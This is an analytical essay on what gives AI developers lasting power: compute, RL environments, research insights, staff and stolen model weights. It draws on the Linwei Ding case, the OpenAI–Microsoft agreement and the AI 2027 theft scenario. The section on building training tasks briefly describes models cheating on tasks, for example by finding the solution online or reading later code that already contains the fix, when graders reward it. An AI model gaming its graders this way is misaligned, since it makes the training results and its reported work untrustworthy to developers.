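Experiments use most of a developer's R&D compute, but that does not prove that new ideas need so much. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) tests this with 36 pre-training improvements that Meta used in Llama 3 or DeepSeek used in V3. For each one, it estimates from the original paper how powerful the researchers' chips were and how many calculations the experiments took, mostly by adding up the calculations used to train every model in the paper.

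Many of the ideas needed very little computing power. The researchers who invented the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, ran their experiments on one eight-chip machine in 2017. A quarter of the 36 innovations took almost no calculation because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics and could be checked without training a whole model, though some of these still needed many chips for a short time. Barnett concluded that researchers could have developed about half of the innovations with no more than eight H100s. Renting eight H100s at $2 an hour each would cost about $140,000 a year.

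Excluding ideas that took almost no calculation, however, the compute used per innovation grew about 2.5 times a year, and the power of the chips used grew about 2.1 times. Compute per dollar grew only about 1.3 times a year, so researchers were spending more money as well as benefiting from cheaper chips. If these trends continue until 2028, a typical innovation will need around 1,000 H100s. Barnett points out that this would still be a tenth to a hundredth of what developers used to train frontier models in 2025.

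These results leave out work that helps explain why OpenAI spends billions on experiments. Barnett had data only on published successes, so he could not count failed experiments or later work to check that an idea still helps in a much larger model. He also left out post-training and everything that closed developers keep to themselves. A small team can evidently invent a good technique, but a developer has to test hundreds of techniques, find the ones that work together and confirm that they still work at full scale before it risks a run costing hundreds of millions. Someone with a copied model and a few thousand chips could do useful research but would struggle to do these full-scale checks.

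### Building places for a model to practise

Reinforcement learning needs a different kind of investment, in environments and tasks. Barber and Denain describe an environment as the actions a model can take and the surroundings that respond to them. It might be a working imitation of Airbnb's website, or a folder of code with the tools to change it. A task adds an instruction, such as finding the cheapest two-bedroom flat in a city or repairing a bug, and a grader that checks the result.

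The developer also needs sandboxes, which are sealed-off computers where the model's programs can run without doing damage. Another system must coordinate the model's attempts with its training. Few outsiders have such systems at full scale. Prime Intellect, a start-up that wants to sell them more widely, describes them in Sequoia Capital's *Building the GitHub for RL Environments* as "locked behind the walls of the big labs".

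Environments and tasks are easier to buy. SemiAnalysis counted more than 35 companies selling environments and reported that OpenAI had bought hundreds of imitation websites. Mechanize, which sells tasks, estimated in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* that training on one task costs $2,400. It assumed that the model makes 64 attempts of 500,000 tokens each at $15 per million tokens, or $480, and that the developer reuses the task five times.

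| Item | Typical cost | Estimate by |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation of a website | $20,000 | SemiAnalysis |
| Close imitation of a complex product such as Slack | $300,000 | Barber and Denain |
| One task | $200 to $2,000 | Barber and Denain |
| Compute for training on one task | $2,400 | Mechanize |

Barber and Denain cite a press report that Anthropic had, by September 2025, discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. At $2,000 each, $1 billion would buy 500,000 tasks, and by Mechanize's estimate, training on them would take another $1.2 billion of compute. The market has grown since. *SemiAnalysis最新对谈* (许), a Chinese account of a July 2026 discussion among SemiAnalysis's analysts, reports that developers' data budgets would pass $10 billion in 2026 and that the best software engineering tasks cost more than $10,000 each. *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement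 Learning, Scale AI Says* (Kantrowitz, 2026) reports that, according to Scale AI, another supplier, reinforcement learning made up more than half of its training work, compared with probably less than a quarter six months earlier. All these suppliers benefit if developers believe they need more tasks, but the prices that several buyers and sellers gave Barber and Denain agree fairly well.

Making good tasks is slow because models find ways to cheat. A model might search the internet for the solution, or read a later version of the code that already contains the bug fix. If the grader rewards this, the model learns to cheat. Interviewees called protection against cheating the most important mark of quality, and one said it takes "many many iterations". Finding experts to write the tasks is easier than managing them and checking their work, which includes checking whether they secretly had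 a language model write the tasks.

The tasks must also be the right difficulty for the model in training, because it learns nothing from comparing its attempts if they all fail or all succeed. Several interviewees wanted the model to succeed in at least 2 or 3% of attempts, and one suggested dropping a task once the success rate reached about 70%. A collection of tasks therefore becomes less useful as models improve, much as a copied model does, and a thief who took the developer's tasks along with the model would soon have to replace many of them.

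A competitor can buy much of this material legally. Suppliers often sell the same environment to several developers, and charge four or five times as much for exclusive rights. Developers build some tasks themselves to keep their plans confidential, and suppliers don't sell those. The training system seems to be a bigger obstacle. One founder told Barber and Denain that developers behind the frontier often prefer to train their models directly on examples of good work, because large-scale reinforcement learning is hard to get running.

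### The size of the leading fleets

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew from the equivalent of 103,000 Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2023 to 1.74 million two years later. Over the same period, the power capacity of its data centres rose from 0.2 to 1.9 gigawatts, enough for about 1.5 million American homes. OpenAI used roughly half of its 2025 compute for R&D.

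| Developer | H100-equivalents, December 2025 | Likely range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million |

OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times its 2025 budget. Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* finds that Anthropic's spending has grown even faster, from $433 million in 2023 to an annual rate of almost $40 billion. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss*, the company has about $895 billion in future commitments, nearly all for chips and data centres, with $70 billion due within a year.

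Individual training runs have grown too, though less evenly. Grogan estimates that training GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019 and that training GPT-4.5 cost about $500 million. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI used roughly 100 times more training compute for each whole-numbered GPT model than for the one before, until GPT-5, which used less than GPT-4.5. Grogan concludes that large pre-training runs no longer protect the leading companies. GPT-5 does show that better post-training can make up for a smaller run, but OpenAI's total compute more than quadrupled in the year it released GPT-5, so the smaller run did not make it cheaper to compete with OpenAI.

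Grogan also relies on a comparison between DeepSeek's $6 million figure for V3 and forecasts of $5 billion to $10 billion for a frontier training run. The comparison is unfair because the $6 million excludes research that partly explains V3's low cost. He is more convincing when he says that DeepSeek published its techniques and that anyone can use them.

### Chips and models lose value at different speeds

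People who think power lies in training capacity often assume that it lasts, and chips do last longer than models. If compute per dollar rises by 30% a year, the figure Barnett uses, a year-old chip should be worth about 77% of its original price, because a buyer could get the same computing power new for that price. Epoch AI's more recent estimate of 49% a year would leave it worth 67%.

A model's replacement cost falls faster, because better algorithms reduce it as well as cheaper chips. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, the RAND framework for protecting research secrets, report that the compute needed for a given level of performance fell by half about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, or nearly threefold a year. Combining a threefold gain with the two estimates for chips gives this comparison:

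| Replacement cost of something that cost $100 million | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | $67–77 million | $45–59 million | $30–46 million |
| Model | $22–26 million | $5–7 million | $1–2 million |

When chips are scarce, they may hold their value better than the table implies. Anthropic recently had to buy $5 billion of extra capacity at short notice and paid far more than it does under its long-term contracts. 许 reports that Musk charges Anthropic three to four times the market rate to use Colossus.

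Better algorithms make an old model cheaper to replace, but they also let the owner of an old chip train a better model on it than was possible a year earlier. Hardly anyone would now want a language model from 2021, but High-Flyer bought 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips that year, and Patel and colleagues say the investment paid off when the fund set up DeepSeek two years later.

If the goal is to keep up with competitors, however, a fixed stock of chips loses value about as fast as a copied model. A company that had as many chips as OpenAI at the end of 2023 and bought no more would have had 6% of OpenAI's computing power two years later. A two-year-old model keeps about the same share of its replacement cost. The company could still train good models on its chips, but it would no longer be among the leaders, so training capacity gives lasting power only to those who keep paying for more of it.

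### What it costs to join the leaders

DeepSeek and xAI (now SpaceXAI) are the clearest recent cases of newcomers getting close to the frontier. High-Flyer founded DeepSeek in 2023, and twenty months later the company released R1, which nearly matched o1 on Epoch's index. Musk founded xAI the same year, and two years later its Grok 4 scored almost as well as GPT-5.

SemiAnalysis estimates that DeepSeek's servers cost about $1.6 billion. xAI spent far more. Renting the 615,000 H100-equivalents it had at the end of 2025 would cost around $11 billion a year at $2 an hour each, though newer chips provide the same computing power somewhat more cheaply. The cost of joining the leading developers keeps rising. Less than two weeks of OpenAI's 2026 compute budget would cover DeepSeek's entire server bill.

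The newcomers could also learn from the leaders' models. Patel and colleagues think that DeepSeek trained partly on data from OpenAI's models, and Anthropic has accused MiniMax of extracting more than 13 million exchanges from Claude. Patel and colleagues also thought R1 had caught up unusually fast because training models to reason was a new technique, so modest amounts of compute brought large gains. They expected the gap to widen as the leaders scaled the technique up. That has not clearly happened, since free models still take seven or eight months to overtake a leading closed one. But so far, money and imitation have done more to bring developers just behind the frontier than to give them a lasting lead.

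Owning many chips does not guarantee a good model. Epoch AI estimated that Google DeepMind was second in compute at the end of 2025, yet SemiAnalysis ranked Google fifth among developers the following July. It attributed this partly to long contracts under which Google had rented its chips to others and could not take them back. SpaceX built one of the largest computing fleets in the world and now rents part of it to Anthropic and Google.

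Buying computing capacity also takes time. Anthropic usually books its capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, and UA.News reports that the company warned investors of possible chip shortages and delays in connecting data centres to the power grid. Someone who stole a model's weights and ordered chips the same day would probably receive most of them after free models had overtaken the stolen one. A government could avoid some of the delay by taking over chips that companies in its country already own, but those companies would then have fewer chips for training their own models.

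## Research know-how and the people who have it

Two developers with the same number of chips can build very different models if one has better algorithmic insights. In RAND's July 2026 framework, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues define these as novel techniques, methods or design know-how that materially improve an AI system. The definition excludes chips, data and finished models. It also excludes publicly available general knowledge, unless a company has built that knowledge into its own software.

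| Category | What it covers | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training and training | Better designs and better ways to train them | The transformer; ways of cleaning data on a large scale |
| Post-training | Cheap methods that improve a model after its first long run | Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which favours the answers people prefer |
| Inference and deployment | Ways to run a model faster or get better work out of it | Compressing the weights; harnesses |

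People who cannot train a large model can still use some of these insights. Post-training and inference techniques are usually cheap to apply, so a small team could use them to improve a model it had downloaded or copied. Pre-training techniques mainly help those who can afford to pre-train.

### How long an insight keeps its value

RAND says two properties affect an insight's value to whoever obtains it. Transferability is how easily the insight carries over to other models, chips and tasks. The transformer works for text, images and sound on many kinds of hardware, whereas a trick for one company's chips may be useless on another's. Shelf life is how long the insight gives its holder an advantage before a better technique appears or competitors independently discover the same thing. RAND says this can take anything from weeks to years but gives no typical figure.

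Someone who copies a model can use it at once without doing any research. A research insight can't be run like a model, but whoever has it can apply it to every model they train for as long as it stays useful. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore consider some insights more strategically valuable than any single model. Their example is reinforcement learning from human feedback. A competitor who had learned the method before its inventors published it could have made each of its later models much more helpful.

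RAND attaches a condition, which is that a stolen training recipe is valuable only to someone with enough compute, data and engineering talent to carry it out. A rough formula shows how much this matters:

value of an insight = (m − 1) × yearly spending on compute × shelf life in years

Here m is the factor by which the insight increases what a developer gets from each dollar of compute. If m is 1.5, a developer spending $100 million a year gets results that would otherwise take $150 million, so the insight is worth $50 million a year. The table applies the same insight, with a shelf life of one year, to the research budgets of three developers and a hypothetical small team.

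| Holder | Yearly R&D compute | Value of the insight |
|---|---|---|
| Small team improving a free model | $1 million | $0.5 million |
| MiniMax (2024–25) | $141 million | $70 million |
| Z.ai (2024–25) | $216 million | $108 million |
| OpenAI (2024) | $5 billion | $2.5 billion |

The replacement cost of a copied model, by contrast, is the same whoever holds it. The formula usually overestimates an insight's value because it assumes that the insight helps with all of a developer's research, and few insights do. Its estimate is too low for Chinese developers who cannot buy more chips at any price, since a better technique gives them something they cannot buy. RAND points out that a thief with no training programme could also sell the insight to someone who has one.

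### Why insights leak more easily than weights

A developer can keep its weights on a few well-guarded servers, but its insights are spread across code, design documents, chat messages and the memories of its researchers, who need those insights to do their work. RAND based its assessment on a May 2025 workshop with 20 experts and follow-up interviews. Participants were most worried about employees who give something away in conversation or at a conference. Some of the most important ideas are the easiest to pass on. For example, the main idea of the transformer is simple enough to explain in casual conversation.

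Some insights are harder to steal because they are too long to memorize. A complete training system, for example, can run to tens of thousands of lines of code. But RAND found no strong relationship between how valuable an insight is and how hard it is to steal, so a company cannot protect itself by guarding only its largest files.

Customers can also learn some research insights from using a product. RAND gives the example of reasoning models. Once OpenAI started selling o1, its competitors knew that a model could improve its answers by thinking for longer, and they could start working out how to train one. Security measures could not have kept that insight secret for long.

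RAND's findings are based on expert judgement rather than a count of actual leaks, and RAND did not measure how much damage the theft of a particular insight would do. But the experts strongly agreed that people are the main weakness. They disagreed about whether the strictest protection is worth its drawbacks. RAND's highest security levels would separate researchers into closed groups, although good research often combines ideas from several areas.

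### Aschenbrenner's forecast

In June 2024 Aschenbrenner argued in Situational Awareness that stealing American algorithmic secrets would be worth as much to China as 10 or even 100 times more computing power. He reasoned that better algorithms were making training about three times more efficient each year, and that the leading American companies had stopped publishing these improvements. At that rate, a country that learned none of their secrets would be about 10 times less efficient after two years and 100 times after four. By comparison, he thought American export controls raised the cost of compute for Chinese developers perhaps threefold.

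He also expected developers to run out of useful text from the internet, after which more chips alone would not produce better models. Companies were working on ways past this limit, such as reinforcement learning and synthetic data. He argued that if they kept their solutions secret, China would be stuck no matter how many chips it had.

Aschenbrenner gave a historical example of what secrecy can do. In 1940 the physicist Enrico Fermi found that graphite was suitable for a nuclear reactor, and a colleague persuaded him not to publish the result. A German physicist, Walther Bothe, then got the same measurement wrong, and the German project chose heavy water instead. Historians still argue over how much this mistake mattered. But Fermi's result is a good example of the kind of knowledge that a copied model lacks, because with that one result the Germans would have known which material to use.

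He forecast that American companies would be years ahead of China if they kept their secrets, but that with security as it was in 2024, they would leak the key breakthroughs within 12 to 24 months.

That period ended in June 2026, and the American lead is months rather than years. Lohn said in April that Chinese models tended to be about half a year behind, and Epoch AI puts the average lag since 2023 at seven months. The leading American companies overtake one another every few weeks, and open-weight models are still only months behind closed ones. Aschenbrenner had also expected both of these gaps to be wider.

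He predicted that the lead would be short if the secrets leaked, so a short lead does not refute him. It could mean that China obtained them, but there is little public evidence that it did. The best-documented theft, by the Google engineer Linwei Ding, happened before the essay came out. China's government could have stolen secrets without anyone finding out, though.

Other explanations fit the evidence at least as well. Aschenbrenner had thought that reinforcement learning would be among the most valuable secrets, yet DeepSeek released a working version, R1, in January 2025, only four months after OpenAI's first reasoning models, and published its method. Barnett found that researchers could have developed half of 36 known innovations on eight chips, which also suggests that competitors can often rediscover a secret with little compute. Chinese developers may also have learned a lot from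 the outputs of American models.

A rough calculation suggests that the United States is unlikely to have secrets worth another tenfold advantage over China, beyond its lead in chips. Algorithms improve threefold a year and training compute grows fivefold, so effective compute grows 15-fold a year, or about fourfold in half a year. A country half a year behind therefore has about a quarter of the leader's effective compute. By one count, the United States has at most 4.5 times China's computing power, which would more than account for that gap. By another, it has about 16 times as much, and Chinese developers would have to use their chips about four times as efficiently as American ones to be only half a year behind.

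There could still be a smaller advantage, because national totals are a poor guide to the size of individual training runs and Chinese models may do better on benchmarks than in real use. The forecast may also have been right about the value of secrets but wrong about how long anyone can keep them. If a technique is worth three times more compute but competitors rediscover it in six months, the developer that found it has a real advantage, but it never grows to years.

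### Knowledge that nobody has written down

Some know-how, called tacit knowledge, is difficult to steal because it exists only as people's skill and experience. Lohn uses the example of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on advanced computer chips. Building one is difficult even with stolen designs, and keeping it running when things go wrong takes decades of experience spread among teams of engineers.

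Training a frontier model requires some tacit knowledge too. The basic methods of reinforcement learning are public, but one founder told Barber and Denain that developers behind the frontier still struggle to run it on a large scale. Someone has to recognise early that a run is going wrong and decide whether to restart it or let it continue. A researcher who has seen several runs fail is probably better at this than one who has only read about them.

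But AI seems to depend less on tacit knowledge than lithography does. DeepSeek came close to the frontier within twenty months of its founding. An AI researcher can test an idea on a small model in days, whereas an engineer cannot build a small, cheap lithography machine to practise on. Any talented newcomer with enough chips can therefore learn much of what an experienced researcher knows by experimenting.

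Lohn warns that companies are now writing down their tacit knowledge. AI agents are most useful when they have plenty of information, so companies are putting their procedures and their staff's experience into files that agents can read. A thief who copied these files would learn much more than from traditional blueprints. If AI developers do the same with their own research, a theft of documents could give away some of the judgement that a company used to lose only when a researcher left.

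The same files would make a company less dependent on particular employees. A developer that has recorded why it abandoned each failed experiment can recover more easily when the people who ran those experiments leave for a competitor. Companies therefore have a good reason to write more down, even though doing so makes them more vulnerable to theft.

### What Linwei Ding took

The most detailed public case of AI theft involved the technology used to make models. Ding, who joined Google as a software engineer in 2019, took more than 2,000 pages of confidential material between May 2022 and April 2023, according to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. The pages described Google's own AI chips, its graphics chip systems, its networking hardware, and the software that makes thousands of chips work together to train and run large models. The department's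 list of stolen secrets does not include weights.

While still at Google, Ding founded a company in China, Zhisuan. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* quotes a November 2023 company document as saying of Google's 10,000-chip platform, "we just need to replicate and upgrade it". The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case* reports that Zhisuan developed software to help train AI models. So Ding hoped to sell other people the capacity to train models.

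Ding's pitch relied on what he knew as well as on the files. Zhisuan advertised its experience with Google's systems, and Ding told investors he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. Some of the material would have been hard to use outside Google because it concerned chips that Google designed for its own data centres. The software for coordinating thousands of chips was probably easier to adapt, at least for someone who had worked with it.

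In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage, which requires an intent to benefit a foreign government, and seven of stealing trade secrets. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports that Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage counts in August because there was too little evidence that Ding knew or intended that his actions would help the Chinese government. Part of the difficulty was that Ding had taken the files months before he applied to a Chinese government talent programme in late 2023, promising to help bring the country's computing infrastructure up to international standards.

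The judge called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" in that ruling, according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. When he sentenced Ding on 1 September, he called it systematic and brazen. The sentence was 12 months minus one day, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* Ding has appealed his conviction, and the Justice Department has appealed to restore the espionage counts, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

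In October the State Department imposed sanctions on Zhisuan and four other Chinese companies, which it linked to the start-up programme MiraclePlus. It said MiraclePlus had bought a share of Zhisuan, which MiraclePlus denies. China's commerce ministry replied that the country's progress in AI had nothing to do with stolen trade secrets, according to the Associated Press's *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026).

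The case is weak evidence of what a government would choose to steal, because Ding worked on infrastructure and may simply have taken what he could reach. There is no public sign that the files helped anyone train a competitive model. The case does show that he believed Chinese investors would pay for knowledge of how to build a training system. GPT-4 had just come out at the time, and a copy of its weights would have been far ahead of any model in China.

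### Files without staff, and staff without files

A dispute at OpenAI suggests how much a developer's files are worth if its staff leave. In November 2023 the company's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Microsoft offered jobs to him and to any colleagues who followed, and more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave. Altman was back within five days, and most of the board members who had dismissed him resigned.

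The board still controlled all of OpenAI's code and the weights of GPT-4, the best model in the world at the time. It gave in anyway, probably because it expected the company to fall apart without its staff. Pressure from investors also played a part. The employees' threat to leave was unusually credible because Microsoft already had a licence to OpenAI's technology and the chips to run it, and most staff who leave a developer have access to neither.

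In March 2024 Microsoft hired Mustafa Suleyman and Karén Simonyan, two founders of Inflection AI, a start-up that made a chatbot called Pi, along with most of its roughly 70 employees. Microsoft reportedly paid about $650 million, most of it formally for a licence to Inflection's models. Inflection kept its weights and could go on using them. Less than two weeks before the deal, it had announced a new model that it said came close to GPT-4.

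The company then turned to selling AI tools to businesses, and before the end of the year its new chief executive said it was no longer competing to build next-generation models. Its existing model soon stopped standing out. Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 passed GPT-4 on Epoch AI's index in July, four months after the deal.

After the deal, Inflection was like a thief who had copied all of a developer's files, except that it had a legal right to them. The weights would have kept working, and new engineers could have studied the code and documents. But they would have needed time to learn why their predecessors had built things as they did, while other developers moved ahead. Inflection is an imperfect test because it had struggled to find a profitable business before its staff left. Better-funded owners might have hired a new team and carried on.

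By contrast, former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021 without OpenAI's weights, and its Claude 3 Opus took the lead from GPT-4 in early 2024. This took three years because the founders had to write their own code, collect their own data and raise billions of dollars. But their experience, with enough money for chips, made up for the missing weights. Inflection still had its weights but did not replace the staff it lost.

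When researchers leave, as Anthropic's founders did, their former employer loses their labour and its exclusive access to what they know. It loses an idea completely only if nobody who stayed understood it.

### Separate terms for models and methods

The agreement that OpenAI and Microsoft signed in October 2025 gives an unusually clear picture of how two companies valued models and research. OpenAI (2025) defined research as the confidential methods used to develop its models and systems, and gave Microsoft different rights to it:

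| What Microsoft could use | Until |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's models and products, including models made after AGI | 2032 |
| OpenAI's confidential research methods | 2030, or earlier if an expert panel confirmed that OpenAI had achieved AGI |

RAND counts a model's architecture as an algorithmic insight, but the agreement put architecture, weights and the code for running and fine-tuning models outside the research category. It did treat models as research if OpenAI intended them only for internal use or research. OpenAI could therefore license its products to Microsoft for years after AGI while withholding a model that it used only to improve its own AI.

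The end date for research methods suggests that OpenAI thought the methods would matter most once it had AGI, and that it preferred to share finished products with Microsoft then rather than the methods. Aschenbrenner would have had the same preference in 2024, when he thought protecting secrets was more urgent than protecting weights. Another, more ordinary explanation is that Microsoft had built OpenAI's models into its own products and needed to know it could keep selling them, but could manage without the methods.

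Under earlier versions of the agreement, Microsoft risked losing even its rights to the models if OpenAI achieved AGI. Willison (2026) traces this clause to 2019 in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*. According to one account he cites, a 2023 agreement defined AGI as systems that could earn OpenAI's earliest investors their maximum return, about $100 billion. The October 2025 agreement replaced this risk with the expert panel and the fixed date of 2032.

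Microsoft and OpenAI changed their terms again in April 2026. Microsoft kept its licence to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, but OpenAI can now license them to others. The terms Microsoft (2026) listed do not mention research methods, so it is unclear whether Microsoft still has rights to them. Willison thinks the AGI clause no longer applies, because Microsoft's share of OpenAI's revenue no longer depends on OpenAI's technical progress.

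Microsoft has been reducing its dependence on OpenAI by building its own frontier models, according to HotHardware's *Microsoft Reduces OpenAI Dependency With In-House Frontier Models*. The October 2025 agreement between the two companies explicitly allowed Microsoft to pursue AGI alone or with other partners. Microsoft may simply want a stronger bargaining position or lower costs. Even so, it has decided that it needs a research team that can make the next models, although it has a legal right to run OpenAI's until 2032.

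## Using a copied model to build its successor

Microsoft needs its own researchers because its licence to run OpenAI's models does not enable it to build their successors. That could change as models learn to plan experiments, write training code and interpret results, because anyone with a copy of such a model would also have part of the developer's training capacity.

The best argument that power lies in the weights is that a copied model can help build its successor. The copy only has to help make a better model before it goes out of date, so it can be valuable without staying ahead of other models. The holder could train the copy further, use it to produce training data for a new model, or use it as a researcher.

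### Training the copy further

Someone with a copy of a model can skip pre-training and go straight to reinforcement learning. This further training could make the model better than the version its developer released, at least at the kinds of task used in the training.

To train a copied model further, the holder would have to supply the tasks, graders and training system. The model's size and architecture would stay much the same, so the holder could not use new ideas that require pre-training from scratch. The developer can also keep training the same weights, with more chips and more tasks. Further training is therefore unlikely to give the holder a better model than the developer's, except perhaps in a narrow field where the holder has better data, as a weapons laboratory might.

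Anyone can use an open-weight model to build its successor. Someone who started from a copied frontier model instead would be about half a year ahead.

### Having the copy make the training data

A strong model can also produce text and tasks for training a different model. Ord thinks developers are short of good text more than of text in general. The web holds about 30 times as many tokens as a GPT-4-level pre-training run uses, but court documents show that Meta's Llama 3 team decided to train on LibGen, an illegal library of copyrighted books, because the team could not match GPT-4 without it.

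In mathematics and programming, a model can generate many proofs or programs and keep only those an automatic check confirms. For essays, Ord suggests several rounds of editing, after which the model would assess the results for originality and errors and keep the best. The model could also read human writing and discard the worst. Where no automatic test exists, a copied model could grade attempts during reinforcement learning.

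Someone who rents a model can collect its answers too, but the developer sees the requests and can cut off the account. Someone who has the weights can generate as many answers as their chips allow.

A new model that learns only from the copy's ordinary answers will probably be no better than the copy. To build a better one, the holder needs better answers to train it on. Ord describes a two-step cycle that might provide them. The first step, amplification, improves each answer by using far more inference. The second, distillation, trains a new model to give the improved answers without the extra inference. The new model then goes through the same two steps.

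AlphaGo Zero, a program from Google's DeepMind that plays the board game Go, is an example of this cycle. DeepMind started with a network whose weights were random. For any position, the network estimated which moves a skilled player would choose and who would win. A search program then called the network thousands of times to look several moves ahead, which produced better play than the network alone but was much slower. DeepMind had this slower player play 25,000 games against itself, then trained the network to predict the moves the search had favoured and the winners of the games. It put the improved network back into the search and repeated the process.

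After 36 hours, AlphaGo Zero was stronger than AlphaGo Lee, which had trained for months and beaten the champion Lee Sedol. After 72 hours, it beat AlphaGo Lee 100 games to none. It stopped improving after 40 days and 4.9 million games, which Ord calculates as 1,960 rounds of the cycle. On the Elo scale of playing strength, the final program scored 5,185, compared with 3,739 for AlphaGo Lee and a little over 3,000 for the best human players. Without search, the final network scored 3,055, about the level of a human professional.

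Ord thinks a developer might do the same with a language model, letting it reason at length and then training a successor to reach the same conclusions without the reasoning. He does not know whether this would work. The gains might stop early, each round might take too long or need a larger model, and the engineering problems might take years to solve. The cycle might also work only in fields such as mathematics and coding, because nobody can judge something like a business plan as reliably as the rules of Go determine a winner.

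A thief would begin this cycle from a much better model than its own, which could save a lot of time. But nearly all the computation in the amplification step is inference, so a thief with a tenth of the developer's chips would need about ten times as long for each round. At that rate, AlphaGo Zero's 40 days of training would have taken more than a year.

### Using the copy as a researcher

Banerjee imagines that OpenAI has an unreleased GPT-8 that makes its AI research five times faster. He argues that if a country behind in the race stole the model, it could speed up its own research fivefold and would find it much easier to leap ahead.

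However, the stolen model would multiply the thief's own research speed by five. If the thief's researchers had been working at a fifth of OpenAI's speed before GPT-8, the model would bring them up to that speed, and OpenAI would still be five times faster. The gain depends on chips as well as weights, because OpenAI would get it by running many copies of GPT-8 and giving them chips for experiments. A thief with fewer chips would gain less.

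Aschenbrenner's Situational Awareness describes a more extreme scenario, the theft of a model that can do AI research by itself. He feared this theft most just before an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI systems rapidly improve AI. With the stolen model, China could start its own explosion "even if they had previously been way behind", because it would no longer need a strong research team.

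A stolen model that assists researchers multiplies the capacity the thief already has, so it helps a thief with a strong AI industry much more than one with a weak industry. A model that replaces researchers supplies the staff and much of the know-how, so the thief mainly needs chips and data.

Aschenbrenner did not expect chips to preserve the American lead. He thought China might be able to build much larger data centres than the United States and might take fewer precautions, so matching American models could be enough for it to win. So far, chip supply seems to be the limit in China, as the head of DeepSeek told his investors.

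He also argued that a theft could take away time the United States would have to make very powerful systems safe. If its lead shrank from one or two years to one or two months, both countries would be forced to race. On this reasoning, a theft could do great harm even if the thief never caught up.

### The stolen model in *AI 2027*

The most detailed account of such a theft is fictional. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) describes a race between OpenBrain, an invented American company, and DeepCent, its Chinese rival. Kokotajlo, who used to work at OpenAI, and his colleagues drew on trends, expert comments and about 25 tabletop exercises. Their numbers are informed guesses, and they have since moved their forecasts to later dates.

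The scenario measures a model's contribution to research by its progress multiplier. A multiplier of 1.5 means that a company makes as much progress on algorithms in one week with the model as it would in a week and a half without it. This includes the time that experiments take. The authors assume that algorithms account for about half of AI progress and extra computing power for the other half, which the model does not speed up. Overall progress therefore accelerates by less:

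overall speed = (progress multiplier + 1) ÷ 2

With a multiplier of 10, overall progress is about five times as fast as normal.

| Date in the scenario | OpenBrain's best model | OpenBrain's multiplier | DeepCent's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early to mid-2026 | Agent-1 | 1.5 | Six months behind; China has 12% of the world's AI computing power |
| January 2027 | Agent-2 | 3 | Still behind; China steals Agent-2 in February |
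| June 2027 | Agent-3 | 10 | Running and improving its copy of Agent-2 |
| August 2027 | Agent-3 | 25 | Two months behind, with a multiplier of 10 |
| September 2027 | Agent-4 | 50 | Two months behind |

In the AI 2027 scenario, China's leaders debate in 2026 whether to steal Agent-1, which would speed up their research by nearly 50%, or wait for a better model. They think they may get only one chance. Waiting turns out to be the better choice because Agent-2 triples the speed of research, although China goes without the smaller speedup in the meantime.

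In *AI 2027*, stealing Agent-2 cuts China's lag behind the United States from six months to two, but doesn't let China overtake. By August, DeepCent has put Agent-2 through more post-training but is progressing at half OpenBrain's pace, mainly because it has less computing power. China has 10% of the world's total, almost all of it used by DeepCent. OpenBrain alone has 20%, and American companies together have 70%. *AI 2027* projects that the gap will widen again.

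Dean (2025) argues in *Security Forecast*, a supplement to the *AI 2027* scenario, that a lead in research speed can compound. The company with the better research model builds the next one sooner, which speeds up its research again. In the scenario, however, Russia gains almost nothing from stealing American companies' algorithmic secrets because it has no major AI project in which to use them.

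One of the scenario's authors later explained that China steals only one model because OpenBrain and the American government could quickly make another theft much harder and slower. China would also be only two or three months behind, so a second copy would help it too little to be worth stealing. He called the decision a toss-up. An outside reader of the draft thought China would probably manage to steal at least the results of later post-training.

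The scenario's own multipliers weaken the argument about cost. Before the first theft, China was six months behind and OpenBrain's multiplier was between 1.5 and 3. At the corresponding overall speeds, that lag equals 7.5 to 12 months of ordinary progress. In the summer of 2027, with multipliers of 10 to 25, a two-month lag equals 11 to 26 months. A second copy would therefore have given China at least as large an improvement as the first, though for a shorter time. The better reason for leaving out a second theft is that it would have been harder to carry out.

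### The same model with a tenth of the computing power

Suppose the leader and the thief run exactly the same model and have equally good staff and data, but the leader has ten times the computing power. How much faster the leader moves depends on how strongly research responds to computing power. A simple formula expresses this with an exponent, *a*:

leader's speed ÷ thief's speed = (leader's computing power ÷ thief's computing power)^*a*

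Ten times the computing power makes research about 2.5 times faster if *a* is 0.4 (10^0.4 ≈ 2.5), and ten times faster if *a* is 1.

| Exponent | Leader has 2 times the computing power | 10 times | 16 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1.3 times faster | 2.5 times faster | 3 times faster |
| 2/3 | 1.6 times faster | 4.6 times faster | 6.3 times faster |
| 1 | 2 times faster | 10 times faster | 16 times faster |

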